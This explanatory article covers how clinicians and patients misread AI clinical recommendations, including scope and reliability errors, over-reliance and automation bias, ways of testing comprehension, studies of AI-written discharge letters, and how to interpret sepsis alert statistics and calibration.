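# Detecting when clinicians or patients misread AI clinical recommendations

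## What it means to misread an AI recommendation

Clinicians, patients and families misread the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system when they take it to mean or establish something that it does not. In health care, that output often comes from clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician or patient a diagnosis, risk estimate, alert or recommendation about care. People can misread an output even when the software is right. For example, a patient may take "moderate risk" to mean that nothing needs doing, or a doctor may take the absence of a warning as proof that a disease is absent.

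### The outputs and the people who read them

The simplest output is a classification. Software labels a chest X-ray or brain scan as suspicious or not, and a radiologist or the treating doctor reads the label. A risk score is a number, such as the probability that a hospital patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors and nurses read most of these scores, though some go straight to patients. An alert interrupts someone's work, as when a prescribing system warns a doctor that two drugs interact. Diagnostic programs give doctors ranked lists of diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms.

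Clinical AI can now also produce prose, using large language models, the AI behind chatbots. Both clinicians and patients read free-text advice. Answers with citations are mostly for clinicians who want to check a treatment against research, while plain-language summaries of test results or hospital stays are for patients and their families.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that, in January and February 2026, 39% of responding US doctors used AI summaries of research and standards of care, 30% used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 17% used it for help with diagnosis. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of US adults turn to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. In the American Medical Association survey, 30% of doctors thought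 that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients told them so. A doctor who doesn't know that a patient has consulted a chatbot can't check how the patient understood its answer.

### Content, scope and reliability

A reader misreads the content of an output by mistaking what it advises or how urgent the matter is. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation*, an article on AI systems that sort patients by urgency, cites "seek urgent care within 24 hours" as an example of advice that often leaves patients less certain than before. Readers also misread risk scores. *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* describes a tool that recommended a mental health referral when a patient's predicted risk of postpartum depression passed 30%. One patient assumed that preventive treatment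 began at 75 or 80, and wondered about the people in the middle. A woman with a score of 40 who made the same assumption would think she was well below the threshold, even though the tool was recommending a referral. Others make the opposite mistake and treat a probability as a settled outcome, a risk that *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction* links to scores presented without a baseline for comparison or any statement of uncertainty.

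An AI output's scope is what it can establish. The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter from the US medical device regulator to health care providers, concerns software whose scope may be misread. The software looks for a blockage in one of the large arteries of the brain, a common cause of stroke, and flags suspicious scans so that a specialist reads them sooner. It can't rule a blockage out. Some products don't examine every artery, and unflagged scans stay in the queue for a specialist to read. Based on reports from practice, the FDA believed providers might not know these limits, and it warned that using the software for diagnosis could lead to missed strokes, injury or death.

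Readers can also misread the explanation that accompanies an AI output by drawing conclusions it doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) use "explanatory scope" for what a reader can correctly infer from an explanation, and call conclusions beyond it out-of-scope. They interviewed nine people about charts explaining an AI's decisions on credit card limits. Participants generally read the charts correctly, but when asked about something the charts did not show, they often made up a plausible answer without noticing. These were lay people judging credit decisions, so the study doesn't show how often clinicians do the same. In medicine, a similar mistake would be to see a chart showing that low blood pressure pushed up a patient's sepsis score and conclude that raising the blood pressure would lower the risk.

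The third way to misread an output is to misjudge its reliability, meaning how often such outputs are correct for similar patients. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that people infer broad competence from success at one narrow task. In their example, a clinician trusts a model with rarer diseases or a different group of patients because it detects pneumonia well on chest scans. They also describe an earlier study in which an AI's explanation contradicted known medical facts and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". The paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how common such reactions are. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a system that is more reliable than they think.

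Scope and reliability are easy to confuse. A pneumonia detector could be right 99 times in 100, and its output would still not be evidence about a broken rib. Telling the doctor the accuracy figure would correct a mistaken view of the detector's reliability, but not a mistaken belief that it also checks for broken ribs.

### Right and wrong outputs, right and wrong readings

An AI output can be correct or incorrect, and in either case a person can read it correctly or misread it. The examples of these four cases use invented patients and the stroke software from the FDA's letter.

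| | Reading right | Reading wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Output right | The software flags a scan that shows a blocked artery. The radiologist opens it first, sees the blockage and calls the stroke team. | The software does not flag a scan, and the artery is open. An emergency doctor takes the missing flag as proof of this and looks no further. The patient comes to no harm. |
| Output wrong | The software flags a scan that shows no blockage. The radiologist opens it first, as the flag recommends, and finds the artery open. Another patient's scan waits. | The software fails to flag a blocked artery. An emergency doctor takes the missing flag as proof that the artery is open, and treatment comes too late. |

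The emergency doctor holds the same false belief in both cells on the right, and the outcomes differ only by luck. Suppose one in 200 patients with an unflagged scan has a blockage. The doctor would then see 199 harmless cases for every dangerous one, and a hospital that looked only for missed strokes could go a long time without noticing the false belief.

A bad result is a reason to look for a misreading, but it doesn't prove that one occurred. In the lower left cell, the radiologist correctly reads the flag as "look at this one first" and follows it, but the advice is wrong. Similarly, a doctor may fully understand a dosing recommendation and have good reason to think the software more accurate than unaided judgement, yet the dose may still turn out wrong for that patient.

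### Over-reliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance

Reliance is about what people do with advice. Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting correct AI advice when one's own answer is wrong. Appropriate reliance is most commonly defined as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

Researchers count these errors differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on the subject. Ten compared only the advice with the person's final decision. Another ten also used the person's answer before seeing the advice, which allows measures such as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The first answer matters when, for example, a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis, the AI then proposes the same one, and the doctor keeps it. Comparing only the advice and the final decision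 would count this as over-reliance, although the AI may have changed nothing. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so they are better evidence about how to measure reliance than about how doctors behave.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by results. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the outcome was unlucky. They also imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. A person who is unsure of the answer should clearly follow the AI, yet doing so counts as over-reliance under the usual definition on the one occasion the AI is wrong. Their alternative, strategy-graded reliance, counts accepting advice as appropriate whenever the AI can be expected to do better than the person. This is fairer to the clinician but harder to apply, because the evaluator needs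 to know how accurate both the clinician and the software are on similar cases.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a similar idea precise. They consider only cases in which the person and the AI disagree, because agreement gives no sign of whom the person followed:

reliance level = P(person chooses the AI's answer | the AI's answer differs from the person's own)

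Reliance on an AI recommendation can be compared with the level that a perfectly rational decision-maker would reach with the same information. Anything above that level is over-reliance, and anything below it is under-reliance.

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no diagnoses, the AI is right in 80 of them, and nothing in the cases shows which 80. The best policy is to follow the AI every time. A doctor who follows it in 70 cases chosen at random will, on average, accept 14 wrong answers and reject 24 right ones, ending with 62 correct diagnoses instead of 80. A case-by-case count would record the 14 wrong answers as over-reliance, even though the doctor relies on the AI too little overall.

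Guo and colleagues also distinguish between the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. Two doctors could each accept 70 of 100 recommendations, with one choosing the cases where the AI is strong and the other choosing badly. Telling the second doctor to trust the AI either more or less would not address the poor choice of cases.

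Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. It is one possible cause of over-reliance, and it can affect even people who know that the software makes mistakes. The standard definition, by Mosier and colleagues (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring), covers two kinds of error. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the system gave no warning, and a commission error happens when someone follows a wrong instruction. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, found both. When the prescribing software failed to raise alerts, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than people working without it. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, distinguishes automation bias from automation complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly because it rarely fails, and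 notes that time pressure and heavy workloads make automation bias more likely.

### Why trust ratings measure none of these

Many studies ask people how much they trust the AI. Raees and Papangelis point out that trust, which is an attitude, can differ from reliance, which is behaviour. People may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have no alternative. A trust rating also covers the system as a whole, while appropriate reliance depends on telling good advice from bad in each case. Two doctors could both give a system six out of seven even if one catches its mistakes and the other accepts them all. The rating also wouldn't show whether either doctor had mistaken a missing flag for an all-clear.

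Agreement with the AI is also a weak measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that a person who agrees with an output may have reached the same answer alone. For this reason, some researchers instead count how often people switch to the AI's answer.

### One-shot and interactive outputs

A one-shot output, such as a score in a medical record or a printed summary, appears once in fixed form, and the reader cannot ask the system about it. An interactive output, such as a chatbot's answer, lets the reader ask follow-up questions.

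The difference matters because nobody can detect a misreading until the reader says or does something. If a patient asks a chatbot, "So I can wait until Monday?", the question shows how the patient understood the advice while there is still time to correct it. With a printed sheet, the same patient may wait until Monday without asking anyone, although a nurse might notice the confusion. Interaction does not always reveal a misreading, however, because people who are confident in a wrong reading have no reason to ask. Most of the unsupported answers that Xuan and colleagues describe came from participants who did not realise they had gone beyond the chart.

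### Mixed effects and missing reasons

Good AI software often fails to improve clinicians' decisions, which suggests that clinicians don't always read or use its advice well. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) screened 5,850 articles for *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and kept 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. They cite a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a chatbot did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the chatbot alone did better than the physicians.

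The evidence on which factors might explain such results is mixed. Nine studies found that AI help improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, six found that non-experts gained more, and two found that experts gained more. Adding an explanation improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened performance in two. Wrong advice had a more consistent effect, lowering clinicians' performance in nine of the ten studies that examined it.

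Jackson and colleagues suggest that much of the variation depends on whether clinicians' trust matches what the software can add. Experts tend to accept less advice, which protects them when the AI is wrong but makes them miss some correct advice. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with these studies, since only five of the 45 measured clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and simulations. Two studies took place in real clinical settings and three used large language models. The search ended in May 2025, before the release of the models in use in December 2026.

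The review also contains little on whether clinicians understood the outputs. The closest measure, used in four studies, was clinicians' own rating of how well they understood the system. When good advice fails to improve a diagnosis, an accuracy score doesn't show whether the doctor misread the advice, doubted it for no good reason, or understood it and reasonably preferred another answer.

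## Testing comprehension with questions

The most direct way to find out whether people have misread an AI output is to ask them about it. A tester shows the output to a doctor or patient, asks what it means or what they would do next, and compares the answer with a key written beforehand. The main methods are factual questions, forward simulation, thinking aloud and teach-back.

### Factual questions

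A factual question asks for something the AI's output states, such as the dose of a new drug. The answers are quick to score, and hundreds of people can take the same test, so researchers can compare two versions of a text.

How well a correct answer shows comprehension depends on the question's format. A reader who guesses on a true-or-false question will be right half the time, and a multiple-choice question lets people recognise an answer they could not have produced themselves. Open questions, which people answer in their own words, are harder to answer correctly by guessing, but someone has to judge each answer.

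Factual questions can identify readers who overlooked or confused a stated detail, but they can miss readers who found the detail and don't know how to act on it. For example, a patient with diabetes may correctly copy out "shakiness can be a sign of low blood sugar" and still not realise that they should eat something sugary when their hands shake.

### Forward simulation

In forward simulation, people study some of a model's outputs and then predict its output for a new patient. For example, a doctor might look at the records and sepsis scores of ten patients, then predict whether an eleventh patient's score will be high enough to set off an alert.

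Questions can expose false beliefs about how the model works. Suppose the model uses heart rate but ignores medication. A doctor who thinks it adjusts for beta blockers, which slow the heart, will expect an infected patient taking them to get a higher score than the model gives.

A doctor can predict a model's scores well without understanding the model. Very sick patients tend to get high scores, so ordinary medical knowledge will often produce the right prediction. The most useful test cases are therefore those in which the model's score differs from what a doctor would expect. Even a doctor who predicts every score correctly may not know what to do about a high one.

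Forward simulation is harder with AI-written prose because a language model can produce different text each time it receives the same request. A tester can still ask people to predict the gist, such as whether a chatbot would tell a patient to go to hospital.

Sometimes the correct answer to a comprehension question is that the explanation doesn't support a prediction. In interviews about credit decisions, Xuan and colleagues showed participants explanations of one applicant's score and asked them to predict another's. One explanation was a chart of how the first applicant's score would change if a single factor changed. All nine participants assumed the same trends would hold for other applicants, which the chart could not establish.

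### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud test, readers say what they are thinking as they read. Xuan and colleagues used a similar method, asking people to explain each answer straight after giving it. One participant reasoned that the applicant's record of paying on time "has the steepest curve so it affected the current result the most". The curve showed what would happen if the payment record changed, not how much the existing record had contributed to the score. If payment record had happened to be the most important factor, this answer would have counted as correct on a written test.

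Spoken reasoning can therefore reveal right answers reached for wrong reasons, and show where a wrong answer came from. But each of these interviews took 70 to 90 minutes. Nine people are enough to discover a type of misreading but too few to estimate how common it is. Having to talk may also make people read more carefully than they would on a busy ward.

### Teach-back

Teach-back tests a patient's understanding and corrects misunderstandings. A nurse explains the advice and asks the patient to restate it in their own words, often presenting this as a check on the explanation, not the patient. If the patient leaves something out or gets it wrong, the nurse explains that point again in different words and asks again, until the patient can restate the advice correctly.

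Suppose an AI-written summary tells a patient to "hold" a blood thinner for two days before a procedure. The patient says, "So I keep taking it." The nurse explains that "hold" here means "stop", and asks what the patient will do on each of the two days. Only the first restatement measures how well the patient understood the summary, because later ones also reflect the nurse's help.

Teach-back can miss a misunderstanding that never comes up in the conversation. Because patients can also repeat advice without understanding it, asking about a specific situation ("What will you do on Tuesday morning?") works better than asking them to repeat the advice. The nurse also needs to know what the AI text said, and may not if the patient consulted a chatbot at home. *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, 2026) suggests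 using teach-back and thinking aloud in future studies of AI-written letters, but lists lack of time among the obstacles to teach-back in practice.

### Questions that the output cannot answer

All of these methods can miss a mistaken belief about scope if the tester asks only about what the output contains. With the stroke software described earlier, a doctor could correctly name every flagged scan and still believe that a missing flag rules out a blocked artery. To find that belief, a tester has to ask something like "This scan has no flag. Is there a blockage?" and offer the answer "cannot tell from this output". Without that option, even a doctor who understands the software has to guess, so the tester can't tell whether a "no" is a guess or a misreading.

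Xuan, Sokol, Hettiachchi and two other researchers used this kind of question in an earlier study, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023). They showed 200 lay adults in the UK explanations of models that predict the risk of chronic disease. There were four types of explanation:

- a description of the model's structure
- a plot of which combinations of patient characteristics lead to which prediction
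- a counterfactual, which gives a change in the patient's details that would alter the prediction
- a feature importance chart, which shows how much each factor contributed

For each type, participants judged one statement that the explanation showed to be true or false and one that it could not settle. They also rated their confidence.

The explanations that people found easiest to understand, the plot and the feature importance chart, were especially prone to misinterpretation. Readers understood the stated information well but also drew conclusions that the explanations did not support. Their confidence was a good guide to their accuracy on stated information, but they were overconfident when they misread. A test with only answerable questions would have ranked these two explanations highly and missed the misreadings. The study is limited as evidence about medicine because none of the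 participants was reading about their own health, and each type of explanation had only one unanswerable statement, whose wording may have affected the result.

In a later online study of credit decisions, Xuan and colleagues evaluated a chatbot for correcting such misreadings. The 316 participants again did substantially better on questions the explanation could answer than on those it could not. The researchers recommend adding questions the explanation cannot answer to the usual measures for evaluating AI explanations.

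Every question should offer "cannot tell" as an option, because including it only where it is correct gives the answer away. Answerable and unanswerable questions also need separate scores. On a test with six answerable and four unanswerable questions, someone who always picks "cannot tell" would score 40% overall, which looks like partial understanding. Separate scores of zero out of six and four out of four would reveal the strategy. Offering "I don't know" as another option helps distinguish readers who are confused from those who correctly see that the information is missing.

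### How often studies test understanding

Most studies of AI explanations in health care don't test whether people understood them. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people used explanations from working AI systems. Only 33 assessed understanding, and 17 of those relied entirely on participants' own reports. The review found only two studies that used questionnaires to test people's idea of how the system worked, and one that explored it with open questions.

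A typical self-report item asks people how much they agree that "the scatterplot with all patients is easy to interpret", but someone who has misread the scatterplot can sincerely agree.

The two studies with questionnaires concerned the causes of cancer and the risk factors for heart disease. Neither drew mainly on people with medical training, although 75 of the 82 studies did. There is therefore very little evidence from testing on whether clinicians understand the explanations that researchers design for them. Patients were also rarely studied, as only three studies looked at how people with a particular condition used explanations of it.

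Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also distinguish between understanding an explanation and understanding the model behind it. In one study, most of the experts could pick out the most and least influential factors in a chart, but the chart did not show them how the model worked. Testing only whether they could read the chart would not have revealed that gap.

Many of the studies were also small, with 16 participants or fewer in 21 of the 41 that were purely quantitative. Almost none reused questions from earlier work, so their results are hard to compare. The search took place in May 2024, and most of the systems sorted patients or images into categories, so the review provides little evidence about text written by language models.

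### Tests of AI-written letters and notes

Researchers have tested comprehension more directly for AI-written documents, especially the discharge letters hospitals give patients. The two largest tests come from Turin. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (2026), Bert, Rosset and colleagues wrote an Italian letter for an invented patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. They used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to rewrite it in simpler language. Participants read one version and answered questions about the diagnosis, treatment, tests and follow-up.

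| Participants | People analysed | Maximum score | Median with AI letter | Median with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults recruited through social media | 341 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Medical and nursing students | 791 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

In the first study, people with no health care background gained the most: their median was 3.5 with the AI letter and 1 with the original. The AI letter gave no clear advantage on the date of the follow-up appointment, probably because both versions stated it plainly.

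Participants received one of the two letters depending on whether their age was odd or even, so this was not a randomised trial. This method probably introduced little bias, since there is no obvious reason why having an odd or even age would affect comprehension, and participants did not know that a second version existed. The AI group in the first study included more health care workers, but the AI letter was still 1.4 points ahead after adjustment for this and other differences.

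The scoring is a bigger concern because Bert and colleagues had not piloted or validated the questions, and the markers of the open answers were not blind to which letter each participant had read. About a quarter of the people in the first study did not finish the comprehension questions. The AI letter's advantage disappears only under the most extreme assumptions, that all the non-finishers who read the AI letter would have scored zero and all those who read the original would have scored full marks.

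A readability formula would have missed the improvement. In the first study, the AI letter scored 48.6 and the original 49.9 on the Gulpease index, which estimates how easy an Italian text is to read (higher is easier). Bert and colleagues suggest that the index may not capture better organisation.

Holderried and colleagues in Tübingen used a more demanding test in a crossover study. They recruited 48 standardised patients, people trained to act as patients, and gave each of them an ordinary discharge letter and a GPT-4 version of it, in random order. The letters concerned high blood pressure, diabetes or diabetic kidney disease. For each condition, doctors had listed 24 points that a patient needs to know to stay safe. Participants answered open questions in their own words with the letter still in front of them, so they did not have to rely on memory. Two clinicians scored the answers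 without being told which letter each participant had read, and they almost always agreed.

Participants fully stated 45.7% of the points after reading the AI letter and 38.5% after the ordinary one. They missed 24.3% entirely with the AI letter and 34.8% with the ordinary one, and gave partial answers for the rest. The AI letter helped most with medication, where full answers rose from 50.8% to 66.9%. It helped much less with preventing complications, where its readers still missed 37.3% of the points.

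Holderried and colleagues also separated points that readers only had to find from points they had to interpret. With the AI letter, participants fully stated 51% of the points they had to find and 40% of those they had to interpret. At least half of the participants missed each of six points, five of which required interpretation. One of the hardest was linking the symptoms of low blood sugar to the right response. Simpler wording improved both kinds of answer by similar amounts, so it did not close the gap.

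A missing answer is weaker evidence of misreading than a wrong one, because a participant may have understood a point but not thought to write it down. Medically wrong statements were rare with both letters, although Holderried and colleagues acknowledge that their method may under-report misconceptions. The participants were also probably calmer than real patients, and most of those whose education was recorded had a university degree.

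The study also shows why the answer key should come from the original medical record. GPT-4 left five of the 72 safety points out of its letters. The researchers excluded those five points from the main analysis and found the same overall pattern when they included them. But a hospital that wrote its questions from the AI letter alone would not ask about the missing points, so a patient could answer every question correctly without learning them.

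*Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* (Lamb, 2026) reports the highest score, 98.1%. The app uses GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to explain doctors' notes in plain language. Fifty-four people each answered 11 questions about five invented cases and together got 583 of 594 right. The questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false and asked about key facts, such as which drug the doctor had added. Participants saw the original note next to the AI explanation, so the score doesn't show how much the explanation helped. Two-thirds of the participants had been to university, and the group might have scored nearly as well with the notes alone.

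Such questions can miss a reader's false impression of how serious a condition is. In the same study, fifteen reviewers, most of them health professionals or medical writers, each assessed ten of the app's explanations. They raised a safety concern in 19 of the 150 assessments, and in eight of these the concern was that simple language might play down how serious the condition was. A reader misled in this way could still name the new drug correctly.

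### When patients only rate the text

Other studies measure only how clear patients find a text. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT* (Anand, Ghersin and colleagues, 2025), 61 patients compared an original MRI report on a fistula, an abnormal tunnel that forms near the anus, with a GPT-4o summary of the same case. On a five-point scale, they rated the summary 1.19 points more comprehensible for a simple case and 1.60 points for a complex one. Nobody asked them factual questions about what they had read, such as where the fistula ran.

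In another part of the study, clinicians checked 250 AI summaries and found invented or wrong information in 29. Most of these errors concerned the position of the fistula, which doctors describe as if the anus were a clock face. Clinicians reviewed the summaries before patients saw them, but a patient cannot tell from the text that "6 o'clock" should be "12 o'clock", and could rate the wrong version as equally clear. The ratings are therefore good evidence that patients found the summaries easier to read, but weak evidence for the improved "patient understanding" in the paper's title.

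Erdem, Kirilmaz and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports* but are more cautious, stating that their study does not demonstrate improved comprehension, because they did not test it. They simplified 100 reports with GPT-5 and asked 100 people without health care training to rate one each. Only 47% agreed that they understood the terms in the report, although 80% thought the text was suitable for patients. Three orthopaedic surgeons had given the same texts a median of five out of five for understandability, so experts' ratings are a poor substitute for asking lay readers.

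People are unreliable judges of their own understanding. Chadwick (2023), in *Metacomprehension Accuracy of Health-Related Information*, notes that earlier research found only a limited link, on average, between how well people think they understand a text and how well they do on a test of it, and that this link varies a lot from person to person. In the Turin studies, ratings and test scores both favoured the AI letter, but group results can agree in this way even if many individuals misjudge their own understanding.

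### A worked example

Suppose a language model writes this instruction for a patient going home after pneumonia:

> Take one amoxicillin capsule three times a day until Friday evening, even if you feel better. Do not take your ramipril (blood pressure tablet) until your doctor has seen the result of your kidney blood test on Monday. Call the ward if your temperature goes above 38°C. Call an ambulance if you are breathless while resting.

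Two imagined patients, Anna and Ben, read the sheet. Anna rates its clarity five out of five, while Ben gives it three and complains that there is too much to keep track of. Both then answer five questions with the sheet in front of them, and every question offers "cannot tell from this sheet" as an answer.

| Question | Correct answer | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. When do you take your last amoxicillin capsule? | Friday evening | Friday evening ✓ | When I feel better ✗ |
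| 2. It is Sunday and you feel well. Do you take your ramipril? | No | Yes ✗ | No ✓ |
| 3. On Saturday your temperature is 38.5°C and your breathing is normal. What do you do? | Call the ward | Wait for Monday's test ✗ | Call the ward ✓ |
| 4. Which symptom means you should call an ambulance? | Breathlessness while resting | Breathlessness while resting ✓ | Breathlessness while resting ✓ |
| 5. Are your kidneys working normally now? | Cannot tell from this sheet | Yes, or they would have kept me in ✗ | Cannot tell from this sheet ✓ |

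Anna scores two out of five and Ben scores four, although Anna found the text clearer than Ben did. This result depends on the choice of questions. Questions 1 and 4 only require finding a stated fact. On those two alone, Anna would score two and Ben one, so Anna would look like the better reader.

Question 5 also suggests why Anna got question 2 wrong. Anna took being sent home as proof that the kidneys had recovered, which would make it reasonable to restart the ramipril. Reading the line about ramipril to Anna again might not help, because Anna could decide that it no longer applies. A nurse using teach-back would do better to explain that nobody yet knows whether the kidneys have recovered, and then ask Anna to say what to do with the tablets on Sunday. Ben needs a different correction, because stopping the antibiotic early is a mistake even for someone who feels well.

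## Misreading risk scores, alerts and performance figures

A reader can copy a number correctly and still misunderstand it, because the number on the screen is often not the one they need. For example, if a hospital's sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 80%, a doctor may think that a patient with an alert has an 80% chance of sepsis. The true chance is usually much lower and depends on how common sepsis is among the hospital's patients.

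### The chance that a flagged patient is ill

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the illness whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the illness whom it doesn't flag. A doctor deciding how to respond to an alert needs a different figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the illness.

Suppose 2% of patients have sepsis, and the alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The same facts look like this as percentages and as counts:

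| | Percentages | Counts among 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 2% | 20 |
| Of these, flagged | 80% (sensitivity) | 16 |
| Patients without sepsis | 98% | 980 |
| Of these, unflagged | 90% (specificity) | 882 |
| Of these, flagged by mistake | 10% | 98 |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 14% | 16 out of 114 |

With counts, the last row takes one addition and one division. With percentages, it takes Bayes' theorem:

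positive predictive value = (0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 14%

An alert is still a good reason to examine a patient, because a flagged patient's chance of sepsis is 14%, up from 2% before the alert. But about six in seven flagged patients don't have sepsis, and the alert misses four patients with sepsis among the 886 it doesn't flag.

Real alerts can perform much like this invented one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use. When results were counted by hospital stay, 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis. When each prediction was counted separately, only about 4% of alerts were right, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. A doctor who asks how often the alert is right could therefore be given either figure, and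 both would be correct.

Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common a condition is. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, note that even physicians mistake sensitivity for the positive predictive value. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found varying degrees of base-rate neglect in many surgeons' answers to written scenarios. In one scenario, a patient has a 5% chance of a broken scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. A positive result from a scan with 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity raises that chance to only about 15%.

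Counts help, but most people still cannot do the calculation. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave 329 medical and psychology students the same problem in two formats. One used natural frequencies, which are counts from a single group of people, as in the right-hand column above. The other used odds and the factor by which a positive result multiplies them. With natural frequencies, 36.2% of students found the right answer, against 21.6% with odds. The most common error with natural frequencies was to give the sensitivity as the answer. When students had to work out the chance of illness after two positive tests in a row, only 10.6% succeeded with odds and 4.9% with natural frequencies.

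A hospital could spare doctors the arithmetic by printing "about 1 in 7 patients with this alert have sepsis". But Schulz and colleagues point out that the probability of sepsis before the alert differs from patient to patient. Someone with an infected wound and a fever is already more likely than the average patient to have sepsis, so "1 in 7" is too low for them.

### When doctors read AI figures differently from test results

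Doctors who interpret a familiar test well may not interpret an equally accurate AI tool the same way. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish general practitioners (GPs) six vignettes about patients with a possible urinary tract infection. The GPs estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated it again. The result was randomly assigned to come from either a urine dipstick, which GPs use routinely, or a hypothetical AI tool. Both had a stated sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 60%, so the GPs should have responded to them identically.

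Participants changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, and by 41% less after an AI result. About a third of those who saw the AI tool barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick.

Distrust could explain a weaker response, but another finding looks more like a misreading. With these accuracy figures, a negative result is more informative than a positive one. If a patient starts with a 50% chance of infection, a positive result raises it to 67%, while a negative result lowers it to 25%. The GPs allowed for this difference with the dipstick but treated the AI tool's positive and negative results as equally informative. They also prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. Because the GPs interpreted the dipstick correctly, Huang and colleagues attribute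 the error to rules learned for particular tests rather than to a general difficulty with numbers.

In three more vignettes, GPs saw both results together. Some learned that the AI tool had already used the dipstick result, which made the dipstick largely redundant. These GPs changed their estimates almost as much as GPs who believed the two results were independent, in effect counting the same evidence twice.

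### Calibration

A doctor may also have a good reason to discount a stated accuracy figure, because it may not hold in the doctor's own clinic. This is partly a matter of calibration. A risk score is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens: among patients with a score of 20%, about 20 in 100 turn out to have the condition. In symbols:

P(ill | score = p) = p

A number between 0 and 1 is not necessarily the probability that a diagnosis is correct. A "confidence" of 0.9 beside a diagnosis may only mean that the software ranked it far above the others, and diagnoses with that score could be right 60% of the time.

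The area under the curve (AUC), the most widely reported performance figure, doesn't show whether risk scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often patients are ill. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the illness has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every score would leave it unchanged but make calibrated scores too low. To measure calibration, researchers group patients with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share who were ill. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

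A score that is accurate at one hospital can mislead at another. Suppose a model is calibrated at Hospital A, where 10% of patients develop sepsis. Hospital B adopts it, but only 2% of its patients develop sepsis. Sepsis produces the same symptoms and test results in both places. At Hospital A, 40 in 100 patients with a score of 40% have sepsis. For Hospital B, the odds need adjusting for the lower base rate:

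- odds at Hospital A: 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.667
- ratio of the two hospitals' base odds: (0.02 / 0.98) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 0.184
- odds at Hospital B: 0.667 × 0.184 = 0.122, a probability of about 11%

The AUC is the same at both hospitals because the model still puts patients in the right order. A doctor who moved from A to B and still took a score of 40% to mean a 40% risk would overestimate the risk almost fourfold.

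Performance varies widely in practice, and base rates are only part of the reason. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs for the Epic model ranging from 0.82 to 0.92. The study recommends that hospitals check the model on their own patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports positive predictive values ranging from 5.8% to 54% across sepsis alerts tested in emergency departments.

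A model trained on unrepresentative data can also compound its users' errors. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 lay people to decide whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, using an AI tool for help. When the tool's training data contained too many dengue cases, participants found it harder to judge when to follow its advice, and the tool's bias and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The sample was small, but many lay people like these use symptom checkers.

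### Relative risks, rankings, treatments and causes

A relative risk compares one person's risk with another's, and readers can mistake it for the risk itself. If an app tells a patient that their risk of a blood clot is "three times the average", their actual risk is 3 in 1,000 if the average is 1 in 1,000, but 3 in 10 if the average is 1 in 10. A patient who doesn't know the average can't tell from the phrase whether to worry.

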